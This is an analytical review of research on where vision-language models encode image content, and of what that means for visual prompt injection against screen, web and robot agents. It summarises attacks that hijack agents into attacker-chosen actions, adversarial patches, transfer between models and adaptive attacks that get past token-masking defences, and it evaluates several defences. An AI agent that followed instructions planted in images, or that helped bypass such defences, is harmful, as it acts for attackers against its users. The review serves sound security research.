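Suppose a model like LLaVA-1.5 receives a photo of a road junction with a sign reading "Mill Lane". Anyone can draw a box around the sign's pixels. Their location depends only on the photo, even if the model can't read the sign. If shrinking the photo to 336 pixels a side blurs the letters, no image token will hold the name.

Image tokens encode the street's name if someone could recover it from their vectors. These tokens may not be the ones for the squares that show the sign, because the image encoder mixes information from all the tokens into each one. The model may also fail to use the encoded name. When a user asks for the street's name, the model might answer "Main Street" even though the tokens encode the correct name.

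Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often this kind of failure happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photos, and trained small probes to detect whether the image tokens held the right answer. The tokens held it in an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for mistakes by the probes. However, a probe's success shows only that the probe can extract the answer, and the model may have no way of doing so.

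A claim about components concerns how the name moves through the model. Attention heads copy information between tokens, and may carry the name from the image tokens to the position where the model writes its answer. They might do this even when the answer doesn't depend on the name, as when the user asks about the colour of a parked car.

An output depends on certain tokens if changing them changes the output. *Beyond Correlation* (2026) measures a token's importance by masking it and seeing how much the output changes. An answer about the sign need not depend on the tokens that encode it. For example, if a user asks whether the photo contains a street sign, the model might say yes because of the junction and a pole.

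### Translating image tokens into words

The usual tool for finding encoded content is the logit lens. A language model ends with a matrix that turns an internal state into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Normally the model applies this matrix at the last text position to choose its next word. The logit lens applies it to an image token instead:

$$p_\ell(w \mid i) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U h_i^{\ell}\right)_w$$

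Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state of image token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the matrix, and the softmax function turns the scores into a probability for each word $w$. If "sign" gets the highest probability, researchers take this as evidence that the token encodes a sign. The method needs no training. But the model learned this matrix for states that are about to become text, so a failure to find the right word is weak evidence that the token encodes nothing.

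Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, applied the lens to 173,173 image tokens from 500 COCO photos, using the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL. A correct object word came first for only 2.03% of the tokens and was in the top 30 for 21.72%. Background tokens often produced function words. When they restricted the vocabulary to 176 words for 62 kinds of object, a correct word came first for 40.44% of the same tokens and was in the top 30 for 89.24%.

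Those higher figures are weaker evidence of location than they look, because the test counted a word as correct if the object was anywhere in the photo. A token from the sky would pass with "car" if there was a car elsewhere in the photo. The 89.24% is also close to what chance could produce. The list has about three words for each kind of object, so a photo with three kinds of object has about nine correct words, and 30 words drawn at random from the 176 would include at least one of them 82% of the time. The 40.44% is more informative, since a random first word would be right only about 5% of the time, but a lens that always returned "person" would also easily beat 5% because people are so common in COCO photos.

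Clement Neo and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, counting a word only if it named the object in the token's own part of the picture. Using large objects and the best layer for each image, they found that the lens gave the right name for 23.7% of the object's tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and 6.5% in Qwen2-VL. The count may have missed some tokens that were right in another way. For example, tokens on a patterned sweater produced a fragment of the word "diamond".

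The low rates are partly due to the lens. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the lens mostly returned punctuation and words such as "a" and "in" until the researchers removed a shared bias toward text from the image tokens. Words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" then appeared in the right places.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, also report that the lens works less well on Qwen2.5-VL than on the older LLaVA. They attribute this to the mixing of image and text tokens inside the language model. That seems doubtful as a full explanation, because the image normally comes before the question and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the question can't alter the image tokens. Still, their remedy, extra training that rewarded each image token for predicting words for its own part of the picture,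 made the maps much sharper.

Even a rough map can help a model answer questions about an image. *VisLens* (He, Kim and Akata, 2026) used a trained version of the lens to match words in a user's question to image tokens, then gave the model a close-up of the matching region along with the original photo. Accuracy rose by 11 to 13 points for three models on questions about a single small object in a very large photo. In a separate test on small COCO objects, the close-up contained the whole object only about 39% of the time. That is enough to improve answers on average, but a filter that missed 61% of its targets would be a poor defence.

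### Comparing tokens with sentences, or with each other

The logit lens compares an image token with isolated words, which may be the wrong comparison because a language model's state for a word also reflects the sentence around it. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, therefore stored the states of words from nearly three million picture captions. For each image token, they looked up the stored states closest to it in direction. A token from a church tower might match the word "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks.

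GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest matches fitted the picture. On average, 68% of image tokens had a fitting match with LatentLens and 24% did with the logit lens, across 15 models and all the layers tested. GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with the researchers'.

The choice of lens matters for written words like those on the street sign. On a square showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which are plausible continuations of the word. Someone using the logit lens to search image tokens for planted text could miss a word that the tokens clearly encode.

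GPT-5 compared each token with a box that included the token's own square and the eight neighbouring squares, and it also accepted matches to things elsewhere in the picture, so the 68% is not the share of tokens that describe their own square.

In *Beyond the Vocabulary* (November 2026), Kitano, Nishida and colleagues searched for structure in image tokens without relying on words. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions, or axes, along which a large collection of vectors varies independently. They ran it on the image tokens of 740 COCO photos, separately for each layer of Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, and looked at the 100 tokens that scored highest on each axis. For some axes, most of these tokens showed the same kind of object, such as zebras. For others, they came from the same part of the picture or had the same colour. The logit lens can easily miss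 information about position, because no single word in the vocabulary naturally means "near the upper left of the picture".

The two studies give different accounts of what happens to image tokens as they pass through the language model. Krojer and colleagues found that the tokens change little and most are interpretable at every layer. Kitano and colleagues found fewer object axes in the middle layers than in the early ones. In the deeper layers, object axes became more common again in LLaVA and Gemma but stayed rare in Qwen, where position axes increased.

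These accounts may be compatible, because ICA detects an object only if it lines up with a single axis, whereas LatentLens compares whole vectors. Kitano and colleagues caution that a drop in object axes doesn't establish that information has disappeared. In November 2026, the LatentLens researchers found a similar problem with their own method. Its scores had fallen sharply in the later layers of some models because a few stored states were matching most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. After they corrected for this, 50% to 80% of tokens were interpretable across all layers in the three models with the largest drops.

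Neither study tested whether the models use the content that these methods find.

### Removing the tokens

Researchers have to change the image tokens to test whether a model uses the information in them. Neo and colleagues replaced selected image tokens with an average token, which removes their specific content. They chose simple photos with a small object and kept only those where the model stopped naming the object once noise covered it. They then asked the model to describe the photo or to say whether it contained the object. They also asked open questions, such as what was on a bed, about a separate set of 100 photos. The table shows how many of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers became wrong.

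| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own tokens (12.6) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| The object's tokens and their neighbours (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Tokens with the highest attribution scores (40) | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Tokens with unusually long vectors (3.1) | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |

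The answers clearly depended on tokens in and around the object, since replacing a larger number of random tokens did almost nothing. Replacing the neighbouring tokens as well more than doubled the damage, although most of their squares would show little or none of the object. The tokens the model needs to name an object therefore seem to extend beyond the object's outline. Simply taking the area around the object picked out the important tokens better than the attribution method, which estimates how much each token contributes to a "yes" answer.

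The selection of photos favoured this result, because it excluded those where the model could name the object from its surroundings. The sample may also have been small, since the percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions are consistent with about 40 photos, although 4,318 passed the selection. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern, and its yes/no percentages are consistent with a sample of 488.

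When Neo and colleagues stopped the final text position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours at every layer, LLaVA-1.5's performance on the open questions fell by about a third. Replacing the same tokens had reduced it by 87%. Much of the information in these tokens apparently reaches the answer indirectly, perhaps through the words of the question.

The effect of blocking attention also depends on the question. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), blocking attention to an object's tokens made models worse at stating where the object was, but barely affected their ability to name it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this method shows how a model performs without a route, but not whether it normally uses that route. Researchers can test for normal use by copying in internal states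 from a run on a different image and checking whether the answer changes to match that image.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used such a swap on pictures with one coloured square on the left and another on the right. Swapping the squares' tokens along with those for the background around them reversed the model's answer about which square was on which side. The paper concludes that information about left and right is spread across background tokens. In the junction photo, tokens that show only road might hold part of the information that the sign is to the left of a car.

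One recent result seems to contradict Neo and colleagues more directly. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, added noise to an image and then restored the original state of one token at one layer. In CLIP, they measured how much this restored the match between the image and a phrase:

$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

Each $s$ is a similarity score, and $\Gamma = 1$ means that restoring a single token recovered the whole score. If the important tokens lay on the object that the phrase described, $\Gamma$ should rise with a token's overlap with that object. Across 100 samples, the correlation between $\Gamma$ and overlap was only 0.062, and in six larger models it was between −0.02 and 0.09. The researchers conclude that influential tokens often lie outside the object.

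Several of the tokens do lie entirely outside their object. But a token inside its object can still score low, because the overlap measure divides the shared area by the combined area. A token wholly inside an object that covers 20 squares scores only 0.05. The paper's main example of a badly placed token scores 0.049, so it could lie entirely inside its object. Restoring one token is also a weak test when the object spans a dozen. The experiment also changed tokens while the image encoder was still mixing information between them, whereas Neo and colleagues changed the encoder's output. The low correlation is therefore not good evidence that objects have no location in the tokens that the language model receives.

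### Background tokens that store the whole image

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest counterexample to the idea that each token describes its own square. In DINOv2, a large image encoder trained without captions, about 2% of tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens appeared mainly in plain areas, where a square looks much like its neighbours.

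The researchers trained simple classifiers to read single tokens. A classifier could identify a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a long one. The long tokens were far better for information about the whole image. On a collection of aircraft photos, a classifier identified the aircraft correctly 79.1% of the time from one long token, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to find squares with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. In the junction photo, a token from the clear sky might encode a city street and hold very little about the sky.

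Adding a few spare tokens, called registers, during training gave the encoder another place for this information, and the long tokens disappeared. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the long tokens to a small set of neurons and showed how to add registers without retraining. But *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) warns that trained registers may not be enough for larger models, and *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) notes that moving information about the whole image into registers can make that information harder to trace to a place in the picture.

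In Neo and colleagues' experiment, replacing the long tokens hardly affected LLaVA's answers. This is compatible with the finding that a classifier can read the whole scene from such a token, because LLaVA doesn't necessarily need that token to name one small object. LLaVA may still rely on long tokens for questions about the whole scene, which the experiment did not test.

### Why attention maps are weak evidence of cause

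Many papers explain a model's answer with an attention map, in which bright areas show the image tokens that received the most attention. An attention head builds its output for token $i$ as a weighted sum over the tokens up to that point:

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The map shows only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Token $j$'s contribution also depends on its state $x_j$ and the matrix $W_{OV}$, so a token can have a large weight and still add almost nothing.

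Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that, in models such as LLaVA-1.5, some image tokens regularly received a lot of attention whichever word the model was processing. Most of these tokens lay in the background. Blocking the text from attending to them had little effect on performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop. A defender who masked the brightest spots on an attention map might therefore remove the tokens that matter least.

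Similar doubts arose earlier about text-only models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two studies from 2019. One found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. The other found that removing the tokens that received the most attention often changed little, while removing some that received little attention could cause serious failures.

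Attention can still help show where an object is. In Veikherman and colleagues' tests, a probe based on attention separated the object's region from the rest of the image almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 for LLaVA and 0.96 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It was much worse at detecting the object's colour, material or shape, scoring from 0.67 to 0.83.

Changing a model's attention gives better evidence of cause than mapping it. The same researchers increased the models' attention to the object's region on questions the models had answered wrong. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where their probes had found the right answer in the tokens, and 12% of the others. About three quarters of the first group remained wrong, so too little attention to the right place can't be the only cause.

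### What a location claim must show

An attacker or defender can rely on a claim about which tokens hold visual meaning only if it specifies the model and the task, because different questions about the same photo can depend on different tokens. Changing the chosen tokens must alter the output much more than changing the same number of other tokens, and the effect must hold on images that weren't used to find them. For security, the tests also need to include hostile content. All the token experiments described here used ordinary pictures, so they don't show where a planted command or a computed pattern would take effect.

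An attacker controls pixels, not tokens. Knowing which tokens matter therefore helps only if changing pixels in the attacker's region can affect those tokens strongly enough to produce the action the attacker wants.

A defender who plans to remove tokens has to show that the same content can't reach the output from elsewhere, and that the agent can still do its job without the removed tokens. If the words on the street sign were a planted command, masking only the squares that cover the sign might leave enough of the command in neighbouring tokens for the agent to follow it.

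## How knowing the location helps attackers

Researchers publish their methods for finding which image tokens hold an object or a word, and attackers can use those methods too. The argument that this gives attackers an advantage has four premises:

1. An attack's success depends on where the model directs its attention or holds visual meaning.
2. Attackers can find out where that is.
3. What they find also applies to the system they want to attack.
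4. They could not do as well by trial and error.

The argument needs all four, and it needs them to be about the model's internals. Much of the evidence that location matters is instead about the screen, whose layout anyone can learn by visiting the page or taking a screenshot. To learn which image tokens a model attends to or uses, an attacker needs the model's weights, or those of a model similar enough to stand in for it. Research on where models hold visual meaning adds only to this internal knowledge, so an attack that succeeds because it was well placed on the page is not evidence that such research helps attackers.

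### Drawing the model's attention

*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of internal knowledge. The attacker is an ordinary user who uploads one picture to a website, where it can appear anywhere on the page, next to any other content. The researchers computed pixel patterns meant to make an agent open a web address of the attacker's choice, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent wrote exactly the right command.

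Researchers tested four open models on simulated pages from six shopping, social media and music sites, including Amazon and Bilibili, with 1,200 test screenshots per site. The attack's average success rate ranged from 16.6% on Qwen2-VL to 50.1% on LLaVA-1.5. Patterns made with Aichberger and colleagues' method, which the researchers reimplemented, succeeded only 5.8% to 11.1% of the time on the same pages.

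The paper shows attention maps for one successful attack and one failed attack. The model's attention was concentrated on the attacker's picture in the successful attack and spread over the page in the failed one. Two maps are only an illustration, and the concentration could be a result of the attack's success instead of its cause. The researchers therefore used attention as an extra signal while computing the patterns, to draw the model's attention to the attacker's picture. The table shows average success rates with and without this signal, and with and without the large set of varied simulated pages used to compute the patterns.

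| Model | Full method | Without the attention signal | Without the varied pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | 32.6% | 28.0% | 16.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.1% | 42.6% | 34.0% |

The attention signal added 4.6 points for one model and 7.5 for the other. The gain is probably real, since it appeared on all six sites for both models. But the varied pages added about 16 points for each model, two to three and a half times as much, and they required only knowledge of the site's layout and typical content. (That knowledge was useful here only because the attacker also had the weights needed to compute a pattern.)

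The website determined where the picture appeared, and the attention signal helped draw the model's attention there rather than helping the attacker choose a location. So the experiment supports a weaker claim than the first premise, namely that an attack works better if it captures the model's attention. Even that isn't certain, because a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer, and the signal may have helped for some other reason.

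*MIRAGE: Stealthy Visual Prompt Injection for Vulnerability Detection in Web Agents* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also explains its attack in terms of attention. (Guo and colleagues' study of phone agents is a different paper with the same short name.) The attacker controlled a region about 300 pixels square, such as an advertisement, on a 720p screenshot. Across 163 tasks and four open models, the agent chose both the attacker's action and button in 70.2% to 97.2% of cases.

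Dai, Ma and colleagues argue that because attention weights sum to one, any weight the attacker's region gains must come from the rest of the page. The arithmetic is right, but getting a large share of the attention doesn't guarantee that the region controls the answer. Their direct evidence is one pair of heat maps for a single token, which they offer only as an illustration.

Their success rates are more informative than the explanation, because they did not use attention weights to compute the patterns. The pixel-by-pixel calculation behind such patterns already reflects how the model processes the image, including where it attends, so a separate map of attention or meaning would mostly repeat information the attacker has. Such a map might still make the search for a pattern easier, as it seems to have done for Zhang, Li and colleagues, but a gain of 5 to 7 points is small compared with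 what access to the model's weights makes possible.

### Where the content appears on the screen

Position on the screen can matter far more than that. Chen, Tsai and colleagues put their planted text in four parts of the image and compared how often it triggered the tool call. Between the best and worst positions, the success rate differed by 46 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 47 for GPT-5.5 and 49 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found this by testing each position, without access to the models' internals. The differences may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had refined the text in one of the four positions and the paper doesn't make clear whether they refined it again for the others.

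Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EVA*, found much smaller effects with pop-ups. Across 100 tasks, they changed a pop-up's position, size and colour but not its wording. Average success varied by only 6.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.7 points for GPT-4V. Searching for better wording while keeping the appearance fixed raised success from 16.2% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 23.6% to 61.4% for GPT-4V. They conclude that appearance matters little once the agent can see the pop-up.

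That comparison is biased towards wording, because the search could find different words for each task, while the figures for appearance are averages over all tasks. If one position worked best for half the tasks and another for the rest, the averages would not show it. Still, the difference is so large that wording probably mattered more for these pop-ups.

The two results are compatible. A pop-up is a separate window that seems to require a response wherever it appears, whereas a line of text in a scanned document competes with everything else on the page. The models and the attackers' goals also differed, and a click is much easier to obtain than an exact tool call.

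Placement also matters for false evidence. In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) moved a misleading word around a picture and found that its effect on the model's answer varied with its position. They mapped this for only two pictures and one model, LLaVA-1.5. In their larger tests, software chose where to put the words using the picture, the question and the correct answer, but no information from inside the target model.

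The *AgentHijack* pattern also failed when the researchers moved it, but they had computed it for one position, so its failure doesn't mean that the model attended more to the original spot.

### What carries over to another model

Attackers can study the internals of a model they can download. Zhang, Li and colleagues consider this a realistic threat because many screen agents run on such models. An attacker targeting a closed model would have to study a different one and hope that what they learn carries over.

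In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that attacks developed on one model carried over almost perfectly to others. They added ordinary interface icons to 885 screenshots to make agents click in the wrong place. A language model proposed the icons and their positions, then revised its proposals according to how one open model responded. The researchers did this once with UI-TARS-1.5 and once with GUI-Owl, and tested both sets of screenshots on 19 models from eight families. The table gives success rates for five of them.

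| Model tested | Random icons (approximate) | Icons developed on UI-TARS-1.5 | Icons developed on GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 22.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% | 31.7% | 32.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4% | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 29.3% | 56.5% | 59.0% |

For all 19 models, the two sets of icons had success rates within 4 points of each other, and for 11 models the difference was less than 1 point.

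These rates overstate what an attacker could expect from one altered screen. The researchers made up to 15 versions of each screenshot and counted a success if any version made the model miss the correct button. With only the first three versions, the rate for Claude was 7% to 8%. A missed click also doesn't mean the attacker controls the agent. Claude clicked on one of the added icons in about 15% to 16% of cases, even with all 15 versions.

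Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that the icons exploit weaknesses common to many models. That seems right, and it is evidence that knowing the particular model helps an attacker little. Icons developed on UI-TARS fooled UI-TARS no more often than icons developed on GUI-Owl did, and the same was true with the models swapped. Developing icons on the target model helped only with the stricter goal of making it click on an added icon, by about 1 point for UI-TARS and 5 for GUI-Owl.

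The attacker knew the layout and the task unusually well. The software that proposed the icons had access to the user's goal and the exact location of the correct button. When the researchers kept its choice of icons but placed them at random, attack success fell by about 6 to 9 points on the two models they tested. Outside attackers would seldom know which button an agent needs next, and most could not put icons all over the screen.

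In the same paper, attacks on Claude succeeded about 5 points more often when Claude proposed the icons instead of a Qwen model. The researchers suggest that a model is good at finding its own blind spots, which would mean that knowing the target helps. But Claude's proposals also improved the attacks on UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, by 5 to 9 points, so Claude may simply be better at choosing icons.

Pixel patterns, which depend on a model's internals, transferred poorly between models. Zhang, Li and colleagues found partial transfer among three closely related models, with success rates of 14% and 19% in the two cases they highlight. The success rate was zero between those models and LLaVA in either direction.

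Dai, Ma and colleagues' patterns succeeded in 8.4% to 14.6% of cases on models they were not made for, with the lowest rate on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average across six models was 10.5%. Two kinds of plain written instruction in the same region averaged 8.9% and 9.7%, and one of them beat the pattern on GPT-5.4 with 13.5%. A pattern computed from one model's weights therefore had almost no advantage over a written sentence when used on another model, although the pattern was harder for people to notice.

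An attacker with a very close copy of the target could do better, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with jailbreak images. A map of the copy's internals might also apply to the target. But Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the benefit of their attention signal only on the models whose patterns they had computed, so it is unknown whether the signal improves transfer even between closely related models.

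### What attackers can do by trial and error

The strongest published results on closed models came from trial and error. Text refined by Chen, Tsai and colleagues triggered tool calls far more often than patterns computed on other models. Lu, Zhao and colleagues used pop-ups to attack five agents, with average success rates of 59% to 85%, relying only on what the agents wrote and did. They needed fewer than two rounds of revision on average to find a pop-up that worked, though the models are fairly old and the attacker only had to get the agent to click.

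*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) similarly reports that a model's written answers guided attacks about as well as the probabilities it assigns to words, which many commercial services don't reveal. This is only indirect evidence about images that hijack agents, because the image attacks aimed to make models misidentify pictures, and the prompt-injection tests adapted a text benchmark.

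Attackers who know where a model represents meaning might need less trial and error. In Chen, Tsai and colleagues' experiment, a typical successful image took roughly 380 queries against GPT-5.5 and 540 against Claude Opus 4.7. A provider could notice hundreds of similar requests containing planted instructions and close the account. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the whole search in private, but that benefit comes from having the copy and doesn't require knowing where the model represents meaning.

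A map of the model's internals would help an attacker if it shortened the search on the attacker's own copy or produced attacks that transferred better to other models. None of these experiments measured either effect. To measure them, researchers could give two teams the same open model and computing budget, let only one team use the map, and test both teams' attacks on a model that neither had seen. Zhang, Li and colleagues' comparison with and without the attention signal comes closest, but it doesn't test the attacks on an unfamiliar model. It also covers only attention, and none of these attacks used a map of which image tokens encode an object or a word.

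## How knowing the location helps defenders

Defenders have gone further than attackers in using maps of a model's internals. Developers are also better placed to use them, because they have the weights of the exact model they want to protect and don't need the map to carry over to a different system. They can also delete image tokens or switch off parts of the model, which no outsider can do.

The harder problem for defenders is telling hostile content from ordinary content. A map can show which tokens influence an answer or which components carry written words, but a harmless screenshot also contains influential tokens and written words.

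### Removing the most influential tokens

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, first tested whether a computed pattern needs all of an image's tokens to work. They took a picture altered all over to make Qwen2-VL output a fixed string. They replaced a short run of neighbouring image tokens with zeros and retried the attack, then repeated this along the sequence. The attack worked as before at most positions, but its success rate fell sharply at a few narrow stretches. They got the same result with an altered square 100 pixels wide and with a jailbreak image.

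A defender can't repeat this search for every picture, since it takes many runs and requires knowing what the attacker wants the model to write. Gradient Token Masking, the defence that the researchers built on this finding, instead estimates each token's influence in one pass forward and back through the model:

$$s_j = \left\| \nabla_{e_j} \|\mathbf{h}_1\|_2 \right\|_2$$

Here $e_j$ is image token $j$, and $\mathbf{h}_1$ is the language model's last internal state before it writes its first word. The score measures how sensitive the length of that state is to small changes in the token. The defence sets the highest-scoring 5% of tokens to zero (about 29 of 576 in LLaVA-1.5), and the model answers from the rest.

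Scoring each token by how much it affects the probability of the first output word fails when the attacker's output starts with the same word as the normal answer. If the model is almost certain to begin with "I" either way, no token affects that probability much, including the tokens that determine the rest of the sentence.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues offer a proof that their score ranks tokens in almost the same order as ranking them by their influence on the attacker's whole output. But the proof assumes that this output is most sensitive to changes in the length of $\mathbf{h}_1$. There is no obvious reason for this to be true, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

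| Attack | Success without defence | Success with masking |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, Qwen2-VL, average of five goals | 90.54% | 0% |
| Whole image, Phi-3-Vision, average of five goals | 99.09% | 1.64% |
| Whole image, LLaVA-1.5, average of five goals | 99.64% | 1.27% |
| Fixed patch, 80 or 100 pixels wide, two goals | 97.27–100% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 320 pixels wide, output a fixed string | 48.18% | 13.64% |
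| Moving patch, 400 pixels wide, output a fixed string | 9.09% | 2.73% |
| Moving patch, 400 pixels wide, leak the user's text | 41.82% | 1.82% |

The percentages are consistent with about 110 trials per setting, so when the measured rate for a patch is zero, the true rate could still be two or three percent. The defence did worst against one of the moving patches, where more than a quarter of the successful attacks still worked. A pattern that has to work in many positions may depend on more tokens than the defence removes. The moving patches were also much larger than the fixed ones, but size can't be the whole explanation, because masking stopped nearly all the leaks from the largest patch.

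A rival defence called DiffPure stopped all of these attacks, including the moving patches, without locating anything. It adds noise to the whole picture, then uses an image generator to clean it up. But this garbles text. In one example, a model given the cleaned-up picture added two wine prices to $233.98 instead of $249.98. The defence that locates the tokens that matter didn't stop more attacks than DiffPure, but it left most of the picture unchanged and took about 0.2 seconds per answer instead of about 4.

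The masking still reduces the model's ordinary ability. The paper's appendix reports that Qwen2-VL's score on a general test fell from 62.3 to 56.8, although the main text describes virtually no loss. On questions about tiny objects in very large photos, accuracy fell from 67.62% to 61.75%. The defence removes its 5% from every image, whether or not anyone has tampered with it, so the loss affects all users.

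### What still gets through

When the attacker's output began with the same word as the normal answer, 24.55% of attacks succeeded despite the masking, compared with 0.91% when the first words differed. With the simpler score based on word probability, 30.91% succeeded, so the new score solved only a small part of the problem it was designed for. The overlap also occurs in two published jailbreaks, whose success rates fell from 71.54% to 7.88% and from 97.69% to 20.19% with the defense.

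Zhang, Ma and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, but only with jailbreak patterns that covered the whole image. Ordinary patterns of this kind had succeeded less than 1% of the time against the defence. One adaptive method never succeeded, but the others succeeded in 4.55% to 31.82% of cases, depending on the method and how much the attacker could alter the image. The highest of these rates was nearly half the 68.18% that ordinary patterns achieved against an undefended model.

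Those results probably don't set an upper limit on attack success, since each adaptive attack had a fixed computing budget. They also don't cover an adaptive attacker who controls one region of a screen, which is the case that matters most for agents. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, have only 4 to 7 billion parameters, and were tested on answering questions, not operating a computer. On a screenshot, the label of the button an agent needs next could easily be among the most influential tokens, and the defence would then delete it.

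One way to reduce the damage is to intervene only when something looks wrong. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this on two models that control simulated robot arms. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few learned features, and found one feature whose activity closely tracked whether an adversarial patch was in the camera image. They also trained a separate detector to recognise the patch from the model's internal state, and suppressed the feature either all the time or only when the detector fired. The table shows how often one of the models, π0.5, completed its task.

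| Setting | No defence | Always suppress | Suppress on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 54.4% | 35.2% | 54.6% |
| Patch appears 3 times | 46.8% | 9.4% | 49.2% |
| Patch appears 10 times | 26.0% | 16.2% | 32.4% |

Constantly suppressing the feature made π0.5 perform worse than it did with no defence in all three settings. Suppressing it only on detection avoided that harm but restored little of the lost performance. The other model, SmolVLA, gained only 1.0 and 1.4 points under attack and lost 4.8 points without a patch.

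Each figure comes from 500 runs. Of the four gains under attack, only the 6.4-point gain for π0.5 is hard to attribute to chance. Even that gain looks uncertain, because a version with perfect patch detection reached only 29.2% in the same setting, less than the version with an imperfect detector.

Detecting the patch was much easier than undoing its effect. The detector caught the patch in 82% to 85% of its appearances and gave false alarms less than 1% of the time. A robot that stopped when the detector fired might be safer than one that tried to carry on. But Horiba and colleagues used a single patch for each model and have not yet tested the detector on unfamiliar patches, so it may have learned to recognise that particular patch.

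### Attention heads that carry written words

Both of those defences target computed patterns. For readable text, researchers have looked for the parts of CLIP that carry information about written words. Besides the tokens for the squares, CLIP's image encoder has a class token, which summarises the whole picture. CLIP classifies a photo from this token alone, so a word on a sticky note can cause a misclassification only if information about the word reaches the class token.

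In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word was scarce in the first half of the layers and then rose abruptly. A probe on the last layer could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

To find out which attention heads were responsible, they added words to the bottom of 10,000 photos and gave each head a score:

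$$T = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}(x)} A_t(x)}{\sum_t A_t(x)}$$

$A_t(x)$ is the attention from the class token to square $t$ of photo $x$ in that head. Each fraction is the share of this attention that falls on the squares with words. Most heads did not attend more to these squares than to others, but a few in the second half of the network did.

The researchers then switched off heads one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking. They left a head off only if doing so improved accuracy on photos with misleading words, and they stopped before accuracy on clean photos fell by a full percentage point. The final list for the smallest model had 8 of its 144 heads, and the longest list had about a tenth of its model's heads.

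A head can attend to words without affecting the answer, so the researchers also ran a causal test. In the selected heads, they shifted the class token's attention from the picture to the token itself. The more attention they shifted, the less likely the model was to predict the written word and the more likely it was to predict the object. Shifting attention the other way strengthened the attack. This is good evidence that these heads carry the misleading information in CLIP.

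Across five models and three collections of photos with sticky notes, switching the heads off raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Accuracy on clean photos mostly changed by less than 1 point and fell by at most 1.74. It fell much more, by 8 to 30 points, on a test of reading the word shown in a picture, where one model dropped from about 66% to 35.5%.

Switching off the attention heads that carry text is a good tradeoff for a model that doesn't need to read. Hufe and colleagues tested this on a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions. Misleading text cut its accuracy on one set of melanoma images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off those heads brought it back to 81.4%.

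However, the method protects only the class token. LLaVA's language model receives the tokens for the squares, which can still encode the words, and Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the benefit for VLMs. They didn't test adaptive attacks, arguing that an attacker can't use gradients to choose words. This argument is weak because Chen, Tsai and colleagues successfully refined readable text using only queries.

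### Newer ways of finding the same heads

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed individual learned features instead of whole heads in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. This worked best in CLIP's middle layers. Two later papers from one group returned to heads but examined what each head passes on as well as where it attends.

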